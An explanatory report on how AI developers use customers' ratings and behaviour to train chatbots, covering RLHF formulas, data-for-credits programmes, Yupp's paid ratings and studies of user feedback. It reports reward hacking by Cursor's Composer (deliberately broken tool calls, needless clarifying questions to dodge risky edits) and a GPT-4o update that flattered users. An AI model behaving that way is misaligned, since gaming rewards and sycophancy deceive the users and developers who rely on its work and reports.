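# When the people rating an AI model are its own customers

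## What changes when the people rating a model are its customers?

AI developers improve chatbots partly by using people's ratings of whether an answer was good, or which of two answers was better. Paid professionals do much of this rating, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, but some ratings come from the people who use the product. Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber pastes in her lease and asks whether she can leave early. The answer is a page long and misses the clause that matters, so she clicks the thumbs-down button and goes back to reading the lease herself.

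According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a subscriber's click on a rating allows the company to train its models on the entire conversation, even if she had earlier opted out of training. Anthropic has a similar policy for its consumer plans. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. Neither policy says the company will train on a given conversation. A developer can also use ratings only to compare versions of a product, and the subscriber cannot find out how her click was used.

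A customer rater uses the product for her own purposes and also rates its answers. Users of a free plan count as customers too, since they often provide their data in exchange. A hired rater earns money for judging answers by written guidelines, usually answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. The same training method can use ratings from either.

### How a verdict becomes a change in the model

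That method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, where researchers used people's preferences in place of a programmed score. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual recipe to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, with a formula for comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

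The developer starts with a chat model that can already follow instructions. People rate its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings so it can score answers that no person has read. Finally, the chat model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's ratings, and with enough training the chat model will learn to write answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

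Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to rate every answer produced in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI trained the reward model on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human ratings. The raters' preferences, including mistaken ones, reached the chat model through the reward model's predictions. Chaudhari and colleagues centre their critique on the reward model because it has little feedback to learn from and can assign wrong values to answers unlike those in its training data.

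When raters choose between two answers, the usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer gets a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, then

P(rater prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning.

Training adjusts the scores to give the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. The error for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the winner. Here, the error is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

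A thumbs rating, a one-click verdict on a single answer, offers no pair to compare. The developer can train a yes/no classifier instead. It gives each answer a score s and turns the score into a probability of approval:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 1.5 means an 82% chance of a thumbs-up. The error is 0.20 if the user clicks thumbs-up and 1.70 if they click thumbs-down.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this kind, built at Meta using the heart reactions that people leave on answers from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10% had hearts, and labelled every answer without one as a "no". Most of the users who left no heart had expressed no opinion, but the classifier was trained to treat their silence as a negative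 response. Because hearts were much more common in the training data than in real use, the classifier's raw output also overstates how often users will leave one, though it can still rank answers.

A harsh rater also affects the two formulas differently. Suppose she in effect takes 2 points off every answer. In a comparison, her harshness cancels out. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0 and −1, and A still wins 73% of the time. In the thumbs formula, A's chance of approval drops from 88% to 50% for the same answer. A low rating can reflect a bad answer, a hard question or a bad-tempered user, and a classifier trained on thumbs has to separate these causes. Comparisons avoid some of this problem, but they require the customer to read two answers when she wanted one.

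Developers seldom train a model on customers' ratings alone. Han and colleagues combined their heart classifier with two reward models trained on hired annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and weighted the three differently. OpenAI also uses a mixture of signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. It also reports that OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs ratings to a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days because the model flattered users. The effect of customers' ratings depends on how much weight the developer gives them, which developers rarely publish for their commercial models.

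Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly on people's choices. Lambert describes one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that works with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses. With these methods, it still matters whose ratings are used.

### Who rates, and for what pay

Developers can get ratings from people in three ways. They can pay hired raters, collect ratings from customers who get nothing in return, or reward customers for their ratings with use of the product.

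For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. It gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. He describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries for about $500,000, with a good part of the early batches likely to be thrown away.

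A developer that pays its raters controls which answers they see and what counts as good. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. A company can't expect its subscribers to follow instructions like these.

Ratings from unpaid customers cost far less than ratings from paid contractors. The developer adds a button, or occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better, and the customer supplies both the prompt and the rating. The quality of this feedback varies. Lambert reproduces two answers ChatGPT once showed him that were so similar in content that the developer would learn very little from his choice. Consent also works differently than it does with contractors, who know that rating is their job. According to the business-plan version of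 Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on customers' conversations by default, but clicking a thumbs button sends Anthropic the conversation, which may then be used for training. An employer can turn these buttons off.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors rated the answers. "Human feedback" can therefore mean that customers determined which prompts the model trained on but had no say in what counted as a good answer.

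The remaining arrangement gives customers access credits, which can be free tokens (the units of text developers use to meter usage), extra queries, a discount or the use of a better model. Their effect depends heavily on what triggers them.

A developer can give customers credit for sharing their data. The customer lets the company keep her conversations and train on them, and earns the credit whether or not she rates anything. She can consent through a single setting. OpenAI, for example, lets the owners of business accounts opt in to sharing evaluation and fine-tuning data, for all their projects or only some. A developer that offered free tokens for turning on a setting like that would get prompts and answers. The tokens wouldn't give customers a reason to rate badly, but they wouldn't encourage them to rate at all either.

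If a subscriber earned credit for each rating, she would probably rate more answers, including ones she had no opinion about. The easiest way to earn credit would be to click without reading, and no one can tell from a thumbs-up alone whether she read the answer.

The obvious fix is to pay according to the quality of each rating, but someone then has to judge that quality. The developer can check a rating of an arithmetic answer against the correct result, but it mostly cannot check a rating of the answer about the lease, because the subscriber's opinion is what it wanted to learn. It can use substitutes, such as whether she wrote a comment or whether other people would agree with her, but customers can learn to produce whatever the substitute measures. Yupp, a site for comparing models, gave credits for feedback and more credits for better feedback, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches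 with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). It has since shut down, as Nico reports in *Paid to use AI*.

### How a customer differs from a hired rater

A reward model learns the preferences of the people who supplied its ratings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to their contractors' preferences, to their own preferences because they wrote the contractors' instructions, and, through the prompts, to what OpenAI's customers found valuable. They also pointed out that a business customer and the people who use its product may want different things. For example, the business might like a model that keeps people on its platform for longer. Replacing contractors with customers changes whose preferences the reward model learns, and customers differ from contractors as raters in at least five ways.

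Customers choose whether to rate, whereas contractors rate everything in their batch except unclear tasks. A subscriber presumably ignores the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in most conversations. Perhaps people click when they have something definite to report, in which case the few ratings that arrive are the informative ones. But if annoyed users click more often than contented ones, or users with free time more often than busy ones, selection bias means the developer learns about an unrepresentative group of customers and may mistake it for all of them.

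Customers also write their own prompts, so the developer gets ratings on the work people actually do with the model, in roughly the proportions in which they do it. However, the developer can't choose the questions. It can show a difficult answer to five contractors and see whether they agree, but it may never get a second opinion on an answer about one subscriber's lease. Rare but dangerous requests may hardly appear at all, so a company that wants ratings on them still has to write the prompts and find someone to judge the answers.

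The subscriber also knows what she meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their contractors "are not the users who generated the prompts" and might misread what a customer meant. The subscriber wanted a yes or no and a clause number, and she can tell at once that she got neither. But she asked because she is not a lawyer, so she may not know whether the answer is right. She might well give a thumbs-up to a confident answer that wrongly tells her she can leave tomorrow. Lambert mentions the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People who put their own opinions into a prompt may reward the answer that agrees with them. Having someone else rate the answers would guard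 against this, but would lose the customer's knowledge of what she wanted. It is also hardly practical in a long conversation, because somebody has to pick an answer before the next message.

A customer who rates a model will use the next version, while a contractor may never touch it. That gives the customer a reason to be honest and careful, because a model trained on her true opinions should serve her better. It could equally give her a reason to exaggerate. If she wants shorter answers, she might mark down every long one, good or bad, to make the model write less. A strategic rating is one the rater gives for what she will gain from it, when it isn't her true opinion. Both motives are probably weak for any one person, since a single rating among millions barely changes the model. They could matter more where the developer adapts the product to the individual, or where many customers want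 the same thing and know that they do.

The last difference is pay. A dollar is worth about the same to a contractor whatever she thinks of chatbots, but the value of access credit depends on how much a customer uses the model. Ten dollars of credit is worth close to ten dollars to a programmer who hits her usage limit every week and would otherwise buy more, and almost nothing to someone who asks three questions a month. An offer of credits therefore attracts heavy users first. They are useful critics because they have seen the model fail in more ways than anyone else, but they differ from most customers in what they ask and how patient they are. The ones who want credits most also have the strongest reason to click through ratings as fast as the system allows.

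## Which AI companies pay for feedback with access, and on what terms?

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free tokens to organizations that shared their traffic with it. The offer covers its API, which other companies use to send prompts from their software to a model, paying by the token. OpenAI planned to end the offer in April 2025, but according to its *Good News! Extended*, the programme now runs until the company gives 30 days' notice. OpenAI's help pages still described the programme in 2026.

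### Tokens for data

An account owner joins by switching on sharing, as OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains. OpenAI then receives the prompts and answers from the projects the owner chooses, and automatically deducts the free tokens from the bill.

The allowance depends on the account's usage tier, which rises with how much the customer has paid OpenAI. Accounts in tiers 3 to 5 get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Accounts in tiers 1 and 2 get a quarter of that. Only some organizations qualify, and an owner can check by looking for the offer on the settings page. The free tokens don't cover tool use or models that the customer has fine-tuned.

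If a request would take the day's total past the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request. In the company's example, a customer who has used 975,000 free tokens sends a request of 30,000 and pays for all of it, although only 5,000 tokens are over the limit. The rule costs customers more when their requests are long. In another of OpenAI's examples, a customer uses 750,000 tokens on one model and 500,000 on another, and pays for 250,000. That is right only if the second batch is split into small requests. If the customer sent it as one request, OpenAI would charge for all 500,000, and a quarter of the day's allowance would be unused. The count resets at midnight UTC.

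OpenAI has a smaller offer that comes closer to paying for judgment. If a customer shares its evaluations, OpenAI runs up to seven of them a week for free. An evaluation is a set of test prompts with a rule for grading the answers. For example, a company that sells advice on leases might keep two hundred leases with the correct clause number for each. OpenAI also offers a discount on reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer trains its own version of a model against a grader it has supplied. A customer that shares the data behind this training pays less each time it uses the resulting model.

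A test or a grader shows what the customer counts as a good answer, and the customer has a strong reason to get it right, because a careless grader would damage the customer's own product first. This data is therefore closer to a judgment of quality than ordinary traffic is, and probably reflects more care than a click. But few customers write evaluations, and those who do are mostly software teams.

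Anthropic used to pay for a narrower kind of data. Its Development Partner Program collects sessions from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, from organizations that volunteer them. In 2025, Anthropic gave members a discount on tokens until July 31, such as $0.09 off every million tokens read from cache (text the model has already processed and can reuse). Organizations that left the program lost the discount.

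The current terms, in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, include no discount. An administrator can enrol the whole organization, and Anthropic notifies the members. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organization leaves the program. In return, members can hope for a Claude that is better at their kind of programming, though their competitors will get the same model. Knowing how many organizations kept sharing sessions after the discount ended would show how much of the data had depended on it.

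xAI, the maker of the Grok models, made the simplest offer. Its undated *Free Credits Program* gave teams $150 a month in credits for sharing their API requests, once they had spent $5. Teams that opted in could never opt out. Teams in the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the United Kingdom could not join.

The offer of credits for data has probably lapsed. xAI's *Manage Billing*, last updated in August 2026, covers prepaid credits and promotional codes but doesn't mention credits for data. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI in some of its documentation, and SpaceXSI's *Security*, from October 2026, says it never trains on API traffic without explicit permission. That policy doesn't rule out the offer, since a programme could ask customers for permission.

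Google includes the exchange in its ordinary pricing for the Gemini API, which has a free tier and a paid one. Under a 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google may use what free users submit, and the answers they get, to improve its products, and human reviewers may read and annotate the material. According to Google's *Billing* page, customers who link a billing account and prepay at least $5 get higher limits and more advanced models, and Google stops using their prompts to improve its products. Google's price list has a row, alongside the token prices, for whether data is used to improve its products, with a "Yes" for free users and a "No" for paying ones.

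Google has since added an option in between, the Contributor Tier. Google's *Data logging and sharing* says that paying customers get up to 50% off the token price of four models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if they let the company use their data from those models. The service is as fast as the standard one. A team that would otherwise spend $300 a month could save up to $150, the same amount as xAI's monthly credit, and one that would spend $3,000 could save up to $1,500. Google's discount grows with every token used, whereas OpenAI's allowance stops growing at the daily limit and xAI's credit was the same for everyone.

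### Why these companies pay for data and not for verdicts

Apart from OpenAI's offer on evaluations, none of these programmes rewards customers for their opinions about answers. OpenAI and Google both collect such opinions from the same customers, but neither states any reward for them. In OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out prompts, an organization can turn on a thumbs-down button that sends the company the conversation so far. OpenAI doesn't mention a thumbs-up button. Google lets paying customers select logs of their own traffic, add thumbs ratings and comments, and share them. This takes far more effort than switching on the Contributor Tier, and an AI developer would probably learn more from each example, but Google offers the discount only to customers who switch on the tier.

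Google also asks users for feedback in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini. According to Google's *Feedback*, users can rate single answers, and occasionally they see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company records the conversation, both answers, the choice and the model's settings. It describes all of this as voluntary.

One likely reason for paying only for data is that this is harder to abuse than paying for each rating. A customer who sends OpenAI a million tokens of nonsense gets only the model's answers to it.

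A developer can also have people other than its customers judge the answers. Google's reviewers may annotate what free users send in, and OpenAI had contractors judge answers to its customers' prompts when it built InstructGPT. A company that already has a way to judge answers may mainly need realistic prompts.

These programmes also reward someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. Suppose a property website builds a lease assistant on OpenAI's API and turns on sharing. The website gets the free tokens, not the tenant who pastes in her lease. OpenAI requires the organization to confirm that it has the necessary permissions, but the tenant isn't a party to the deal. Similarly, in Anthropic's programme an administrator decides on sharing for every programmer in the organization.

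The terms probably also keep some kinds of work out of the data customers share. OpenAI and Google both ask customers not to share sensitive or confidential material, and OpenAI lets an organization share some projects and withhold others. A careful law firm would share its experiments and withhold its clients' leases, so the developer would see plenty of test traffic but little of the work that matters most to the firm.

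### A proposal to pay for checked scores

In December 2023, a year before OpenAI's free tokens, *Crowdsourcing Feedback for Large Language Models by Granting Query Credits* (Smith and Azose, 2023) proposed giving users extra queries in exchange for scoring a model's answers. Models are expensive to run, so providers limit how many queries each user gets, and hiring people to rate answers is expensive too. Under the scheme, users who have reached their limit can get more queries, and the provider gets the ratings it needs.

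Smith and Azose allow for the response she scores to be an answer to one of her earlier queries, to a query from the developer or a testing system, or to another user's query if that user has given permission. She is a customer rater only when the query is her own, because scoring answers to other people's queries is a hired rater's work, done here in exchange for queries.

The provider checks a user's scores before relying on them. It either gives her known-answer questions, which are rating tasks it already knows the right answer to, or compares her score with the spread of scores other users gave the same query.

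Neither check works directly on a new answer about her lease, because the answer has no known rating and no scores from other users. The provider would need her permission to show the lease to other people. It could instead test her on strangers' queries and, if she did well, trust her ratings of answers to her own queries. Doing well would show that she can rate carefully when she might be facing a test, which is some evidence, but not proof, that her other ratings are careful too.

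If the provider compares her scores with other users' and her tastes are unusual, she could also lose the credit by scoring honestly. Peer prediction is an attempt to design payments that avoid this problem.

### Free use with a vote attached

Several public projects let people use chatbots for free and ask them to vote on the answers, without paying per vote. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and can vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rank the models. Visitors can read both answers and leave without voting, so the free access is not payment for a vote.

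Copilot Arena put the same comparison into a code editor. A programmer sees two suggested completions and votes by accepting the one she prefers. She is less likely to choose carelessly because the accepted code goes into her file. SEAL Showdown is a similar ranking from Scale AI, one of the companies through which OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors. It draws on votes from users of a chat application that Scale provides.

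WildChat offered people free use of OpenAI's chat models in exchange for permission to collect and publish their transcripts. It didn't ask them to vote. It belongs with the data programmes above, except that the person who typed the prompts also gave the consent and got the access.

In each case, how people got access affected who took part. Copilot Arena's voters were programmers willing to install an experimental extension. WildChat's users had found a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so they were probably more technical than ChatGPT's users. Some of them presumably came because they could not or would not pay for a subscription. People who visit Arena may be there mainly to compare models. All of these people count as customer raters because they brought their own prompts, but they were not necessarily much like the subscriber with the lease.

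### Yupp's credits

Yupp went further than any of these projects by charging users for prompts, paying them for feedback and letting them cash out the difference. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne, both formerly of Google, founded the company in 2024 and opened the site in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. The site offered more than 500 models at launch and later more than 800, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

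New users got some credits for signing up. A prompt cost 50 credits by default, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless, but the price varied with the model and the task. Users saw at least two answers side by side, picked the better one and gave reasons, such as its style or speed. They then scratched off a digital card to see how many credits they had won. The usual prize was 0 to 250 credits, according to the Tom's Guide review *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*. The reviewer noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more credits, but otherwise found the prizes so random that two equally useful ratings might earn very different amounts. Bankless also complained that the rewards were sporadic.

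A thousand credits were worth a dollar, so a prompt cost about 5 cents and a card paid up to 25 cents. If the cards averaged 125 credits, the middle of the range, the user would clear 75 credits, or 7.5 cents, per round. Tom's Guide estimates earnings of roughly $1 to $5 an hour, which would take between 13 and 67 rounds at that rate. To earn $5 an hour, she would have 54 seconds per round to write a prompt, wait for two answers, read them, choose one and explain why. She would have more than four minutes per round, enough to read the answers properly, if she earned only $1 an hour.

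The reviewer earned more than that, making $6 in about half an hour. The cards alone seem unlikely to account for this. Even if every card had paid the full 250 credits, the reviewer would have needed 30 rounds, one a minute, to net 6,000 credits after paying for the prompts. Sign-up credits may explain part of the sum, in which case the first half hour is a poor guide to what regular users earned.

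Yupp limited withdrawals to $10 a day and $50 a month, according to Tom's Guide, which also reports that users needed a balance of 5,000 credits before their first withdrawal. Bankless gives that minimum as 6,000. Yupp paid through services such as PayPal or in cryptocurrency. Users who reached the monthly limit could still spend credits on prompts, so for the rest of the month they were paid only in access. The company could hardly have operated without a limit. Even at $50 each, withdrawals by all 1.3 million people who eventually signed up would have totaled $65 million in a single month, about twice what Yupp had raised.

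Not all of those people were regular users. YesPress describes the 1.3 million as registered users and also lists an active community of 90,000, but it doesn't make clear whether those 90,000 rated answers or joined a forum. It is hard to tell from the number of accounts how many people supplied most of the ratings.

The scheme's advantage was that the ratings came from people who were using the models anyway, as they read the answers. Bankless praised it for capturing real preferences during real use, unlike sites that assign artificial tasks. But the rewards gave people a reason to invent tasks. Tom's Guide advised anyone who wanted to earn more to find prompts that challenge the models, such as coding, image generation and logic puzzles. A person who types in a logic puzzle only to earn more has no use for the answer. She is closer to a hired rater who writes her own prompts and works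 without guidelines.

Yupp's investors thought technology would keep the ratings trustworthy. *Investing in Yupp*, published by a16z crypto, which led the funding, explained that each choice became a digitally signed packet of preference data, and claimed that nobody could manipulate the rewards or the results. A signature can show that a particular account made a particular choice and that nobody has altered the record since, but it can't show that the person using the account read the answers, which is what a buyer of the data most needed them to do.

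Yupp also made none of the leading models it offered. It sold the preference data to AI companies, and its users were customers of Yupp, not of OpenAI or Google. When OpenAI gives away tokens, it pays to run its own model. Yupp presumably had to buy most of the access it gave users from the companies that owned the models, pay some of those users in cash as well, and recover these costs by selling the ratings. Its users also had different motives. A ChatGPT subscriber may hope that her ratings will improve her own chatbot, while a Yupp user comparing two unfamiliar models had less reason to expect anything back except the credits.

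### Why Yupp closed

Yupp announced on March 31, 2026 that it was closing, less than a year after its launch. Users could read their old chats and download their data until April 15. According to Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, the main reason its founder, Gupta, gave was that the company had not reached a strong product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted the product enough to sustain a business. Infinity Compliance quotes him as writing that it is best to "acknowledge what's not working early", and that the company would return its remaining money to investors.

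According to Nico, the founders also pointed to a shift towards AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. A side-by-side comparison of two written answers matters less when the user wants a task done.

Nico adds two explanations to those the founders reportedly gave. The first is that AI companies were spending their money elsewhere. He cites TechCrunch's reporting that they increasingly relied on people with doctorates and other specialists for the feedback used in reinforcement learning. Several AI companies did pay for Yupp's data, but Nico judges it useful but not essential enough to support a business. The second is that people enjoy comparing models once and then want a single one that works. Yupp had added a "Help Me Choose" feature, which he takes as a sign that its users were tired of choosing.

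A third possible explanation is that people who rate for scratch cards rate badly and the buyers noticed. People do farm credits on sites like this, but neither the founders' reported statements nor Nico's account mentions bad ratings. Yupp could have failed even with excellent ratings, because a company that wants a chemist's opinion on a chemistry answer will not buy a million honest opinions from people who aren't chemists.

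## What can customers tell a developer that hired raters cannot?

The main argument for customer ratings is that customers know why they asked a question and whether the answer worked when they tried it. A chemist hired to rate answers can judge a chemistry answer better than most customers can, but doesn't know either of these things.

### What a hired rater has to guess

The subscriber with the lease might want to leave because she has a job in another city, or because the boiler has been broken since October. In the second case, a good answer would also cover the landlord's duty to make repairs. If she doesn't give her reason, a hired rater has to guess it.

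Gaps like this are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 queries from datasets used to test chatbots and asked three language models which ones needed more context. All three picked the same 1,881. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure. Hired raters then compared pairs of answers, sometimes with a list of invented details about the person asking and sometimes without.

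When raters had the details, they agreed with each other slightly more often and were less likely to justify their choices by style, tone or length. The results changed more when the chatbots got the details too. Raters had preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without the details, but now they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. A developer that relied on the first set of ratings would have chosen the model that was worse at adapting to a person's situation.

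Language models invented the details, so this experiment shows what hired raters lack, but not that real customers would rate better. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared people's satisfaction with their own conversations to the judgments of outside labelers. In about a third of conversations, the user agreed with the minority of labelers, so a majority vote would have misrecorded the user's opinion. In a looser analogy, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) tested how well human annotators and language models could identify the emotions writers meant to express in their posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

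Customers can each apply their own standard, while the written guidelines that make hired raters more consistent usually set one standard for everybody. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. An estimated 50% wanted full, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. A guideline to prefer short answers would serve the smaller group at the expense of the larger one.

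Customers also keep supplying new prompts. A batch that a developer commissions in spring can't include questions about a software library released in summer. Customers' prompts are also more varied, though perhaps only slightly. On a measure of how much prompts differ in meaning, Jin and colleagues scored WildChat at 0.865 and two widely used sets of annotated feedback at 0.848 and 0.751.

### What customers write next

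A thumbs-down conveys little of what the customer knows. Her next message often contains more, such as a request to label the y-axis of a chart. Jin and colleagues count only about 1% of the messages in WildChat as praise, but 27% as another attempt at the request with some feedback. Written feedback like this is far more common than the hearts on Meta's chatbot.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, message by message. In their WildChat sample, 165 of 179 follow-up messages contained feedback, whereas the figures from Jin and colleagues imply less than half. Part of the gap probably arises because Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request as feedback, while Jin and colleagues counted a heavily reworded one as a new request. Both found that praise was rare, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users sometimes praised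 models for complying with harmful requests.

Researchers disagree about whether these messages make good training data. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which the customer had complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new answer to the original request. They gave it the complaint in one version but not in the other. They then trained two small models on the new answers, aiming to teach them to do what customers would otherwise have to ask for, such as labeling the y-axis.

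On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, the complaints mostly helped. Vicuna, one of the small models, scored 6.86 after training on WildChat answers written using the complaints and 6.38 after training on answers written without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, the complaints hurt. Vicuna scored 23.4 with them and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

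Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is how researchers measure success. They planted errors in good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without help and 96% when told how to fix them, while the smaller model's rate rose from 43% to 78%. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller.

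Telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised its success rate from 49% to 60% on a subset of the planted errors. Full instructions raised it to 81%. A developer that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore probably misses much of what its customers could tell it.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another language model which answer was better. In real conversations, this judge chose the fixed answer 34% of the time when the larger model had written both answers, and 54% when the smaller one had. If automatic judges miss repairs this often, studies that rely on them will underrate the value of customers' feedback.

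This is a serious objection to the results of Liu and colleagues, who used automatic scoring throughout, but the evidence from real conversations is shaky. For that evidence, a language model checked each answer against the customer's complaint to decide whether it had fixed the problem. A model that has read the complaint before answering will naturally do better on that test, and the test agreed only weakly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also repaired individual answers and didn't train a model on them. Training raises a further problem, because many complaints are personal. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the next person to ask may not want a vegan one. The researchers' filter classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question.

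Jin and colleagues tried to account for personal tastes when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They had it rewrite answers that customers had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. During training, they also gave it a summary of each customer's preferences. An AI judge then compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the customer's history into account. The model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after.

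Much of that gain didn't depend on the complaints. When the model rewrote the same answers from scratch, without seeing the complaints, training on the rewrites still raised its win rate to 46.3%. The complaints and the preference summaries together added about 6 points. The data also needed heavy filtering. Without a reward model to remove bad rewrites and low-quality examples, the gain over the untrained model shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Variety among the customers also helped, since data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten.

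Filtering may not always be necessary. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports gains on standard benchmarks from training on raw WildChat conversations. A model often answers better once it has seen the customer's follow-up, and the method trains it to answer that way from the start.

### What programmers accept and keep

Cursor, which makes a code editor, learns from what its customers do with the code it gives them. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets an enormous amount of feedback without asking for ratings.

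Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to withhold suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

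The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing each one and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones.

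Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects customers' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, which is a good reason to learn from real customers. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product, Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The improvements are modest, but a hired rater can't see whether the programmer kept the code.

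The training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured instead of doing the task better. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

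Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real customers are trying to get work done, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. Their argument is only partly convincing. Customers may well have found the needless questions annoying, but the reward didn't reflect that, and Cursor's engineers found the problem by monitoring the model.

### Verdicts the customer can check

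Programmers can judge an answer better than most customers because they can run the code. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much this matters with small models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Language models or simple programs played all the customers.

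Most runs used a simulated shop, where the customer knew whether the model had bought the right thing. Models that learned from the true outcome rose from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Most of this gain came from learning to complete a purchase at all. Models that judged their own work averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two weeks. In year-long runs where the model also heard the customer's reaction but still judged its own work, the average score ended at 5.

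Kongsilp also built a separate model to classify the customers' reactions. One version treated politeness as approval, recording a success when a shopper got nothing, warmly thanked the model serving them for trying, and left. Three of the five runs that used this version collapsed after the first night, having trained on one to three of these mislabeled failures.

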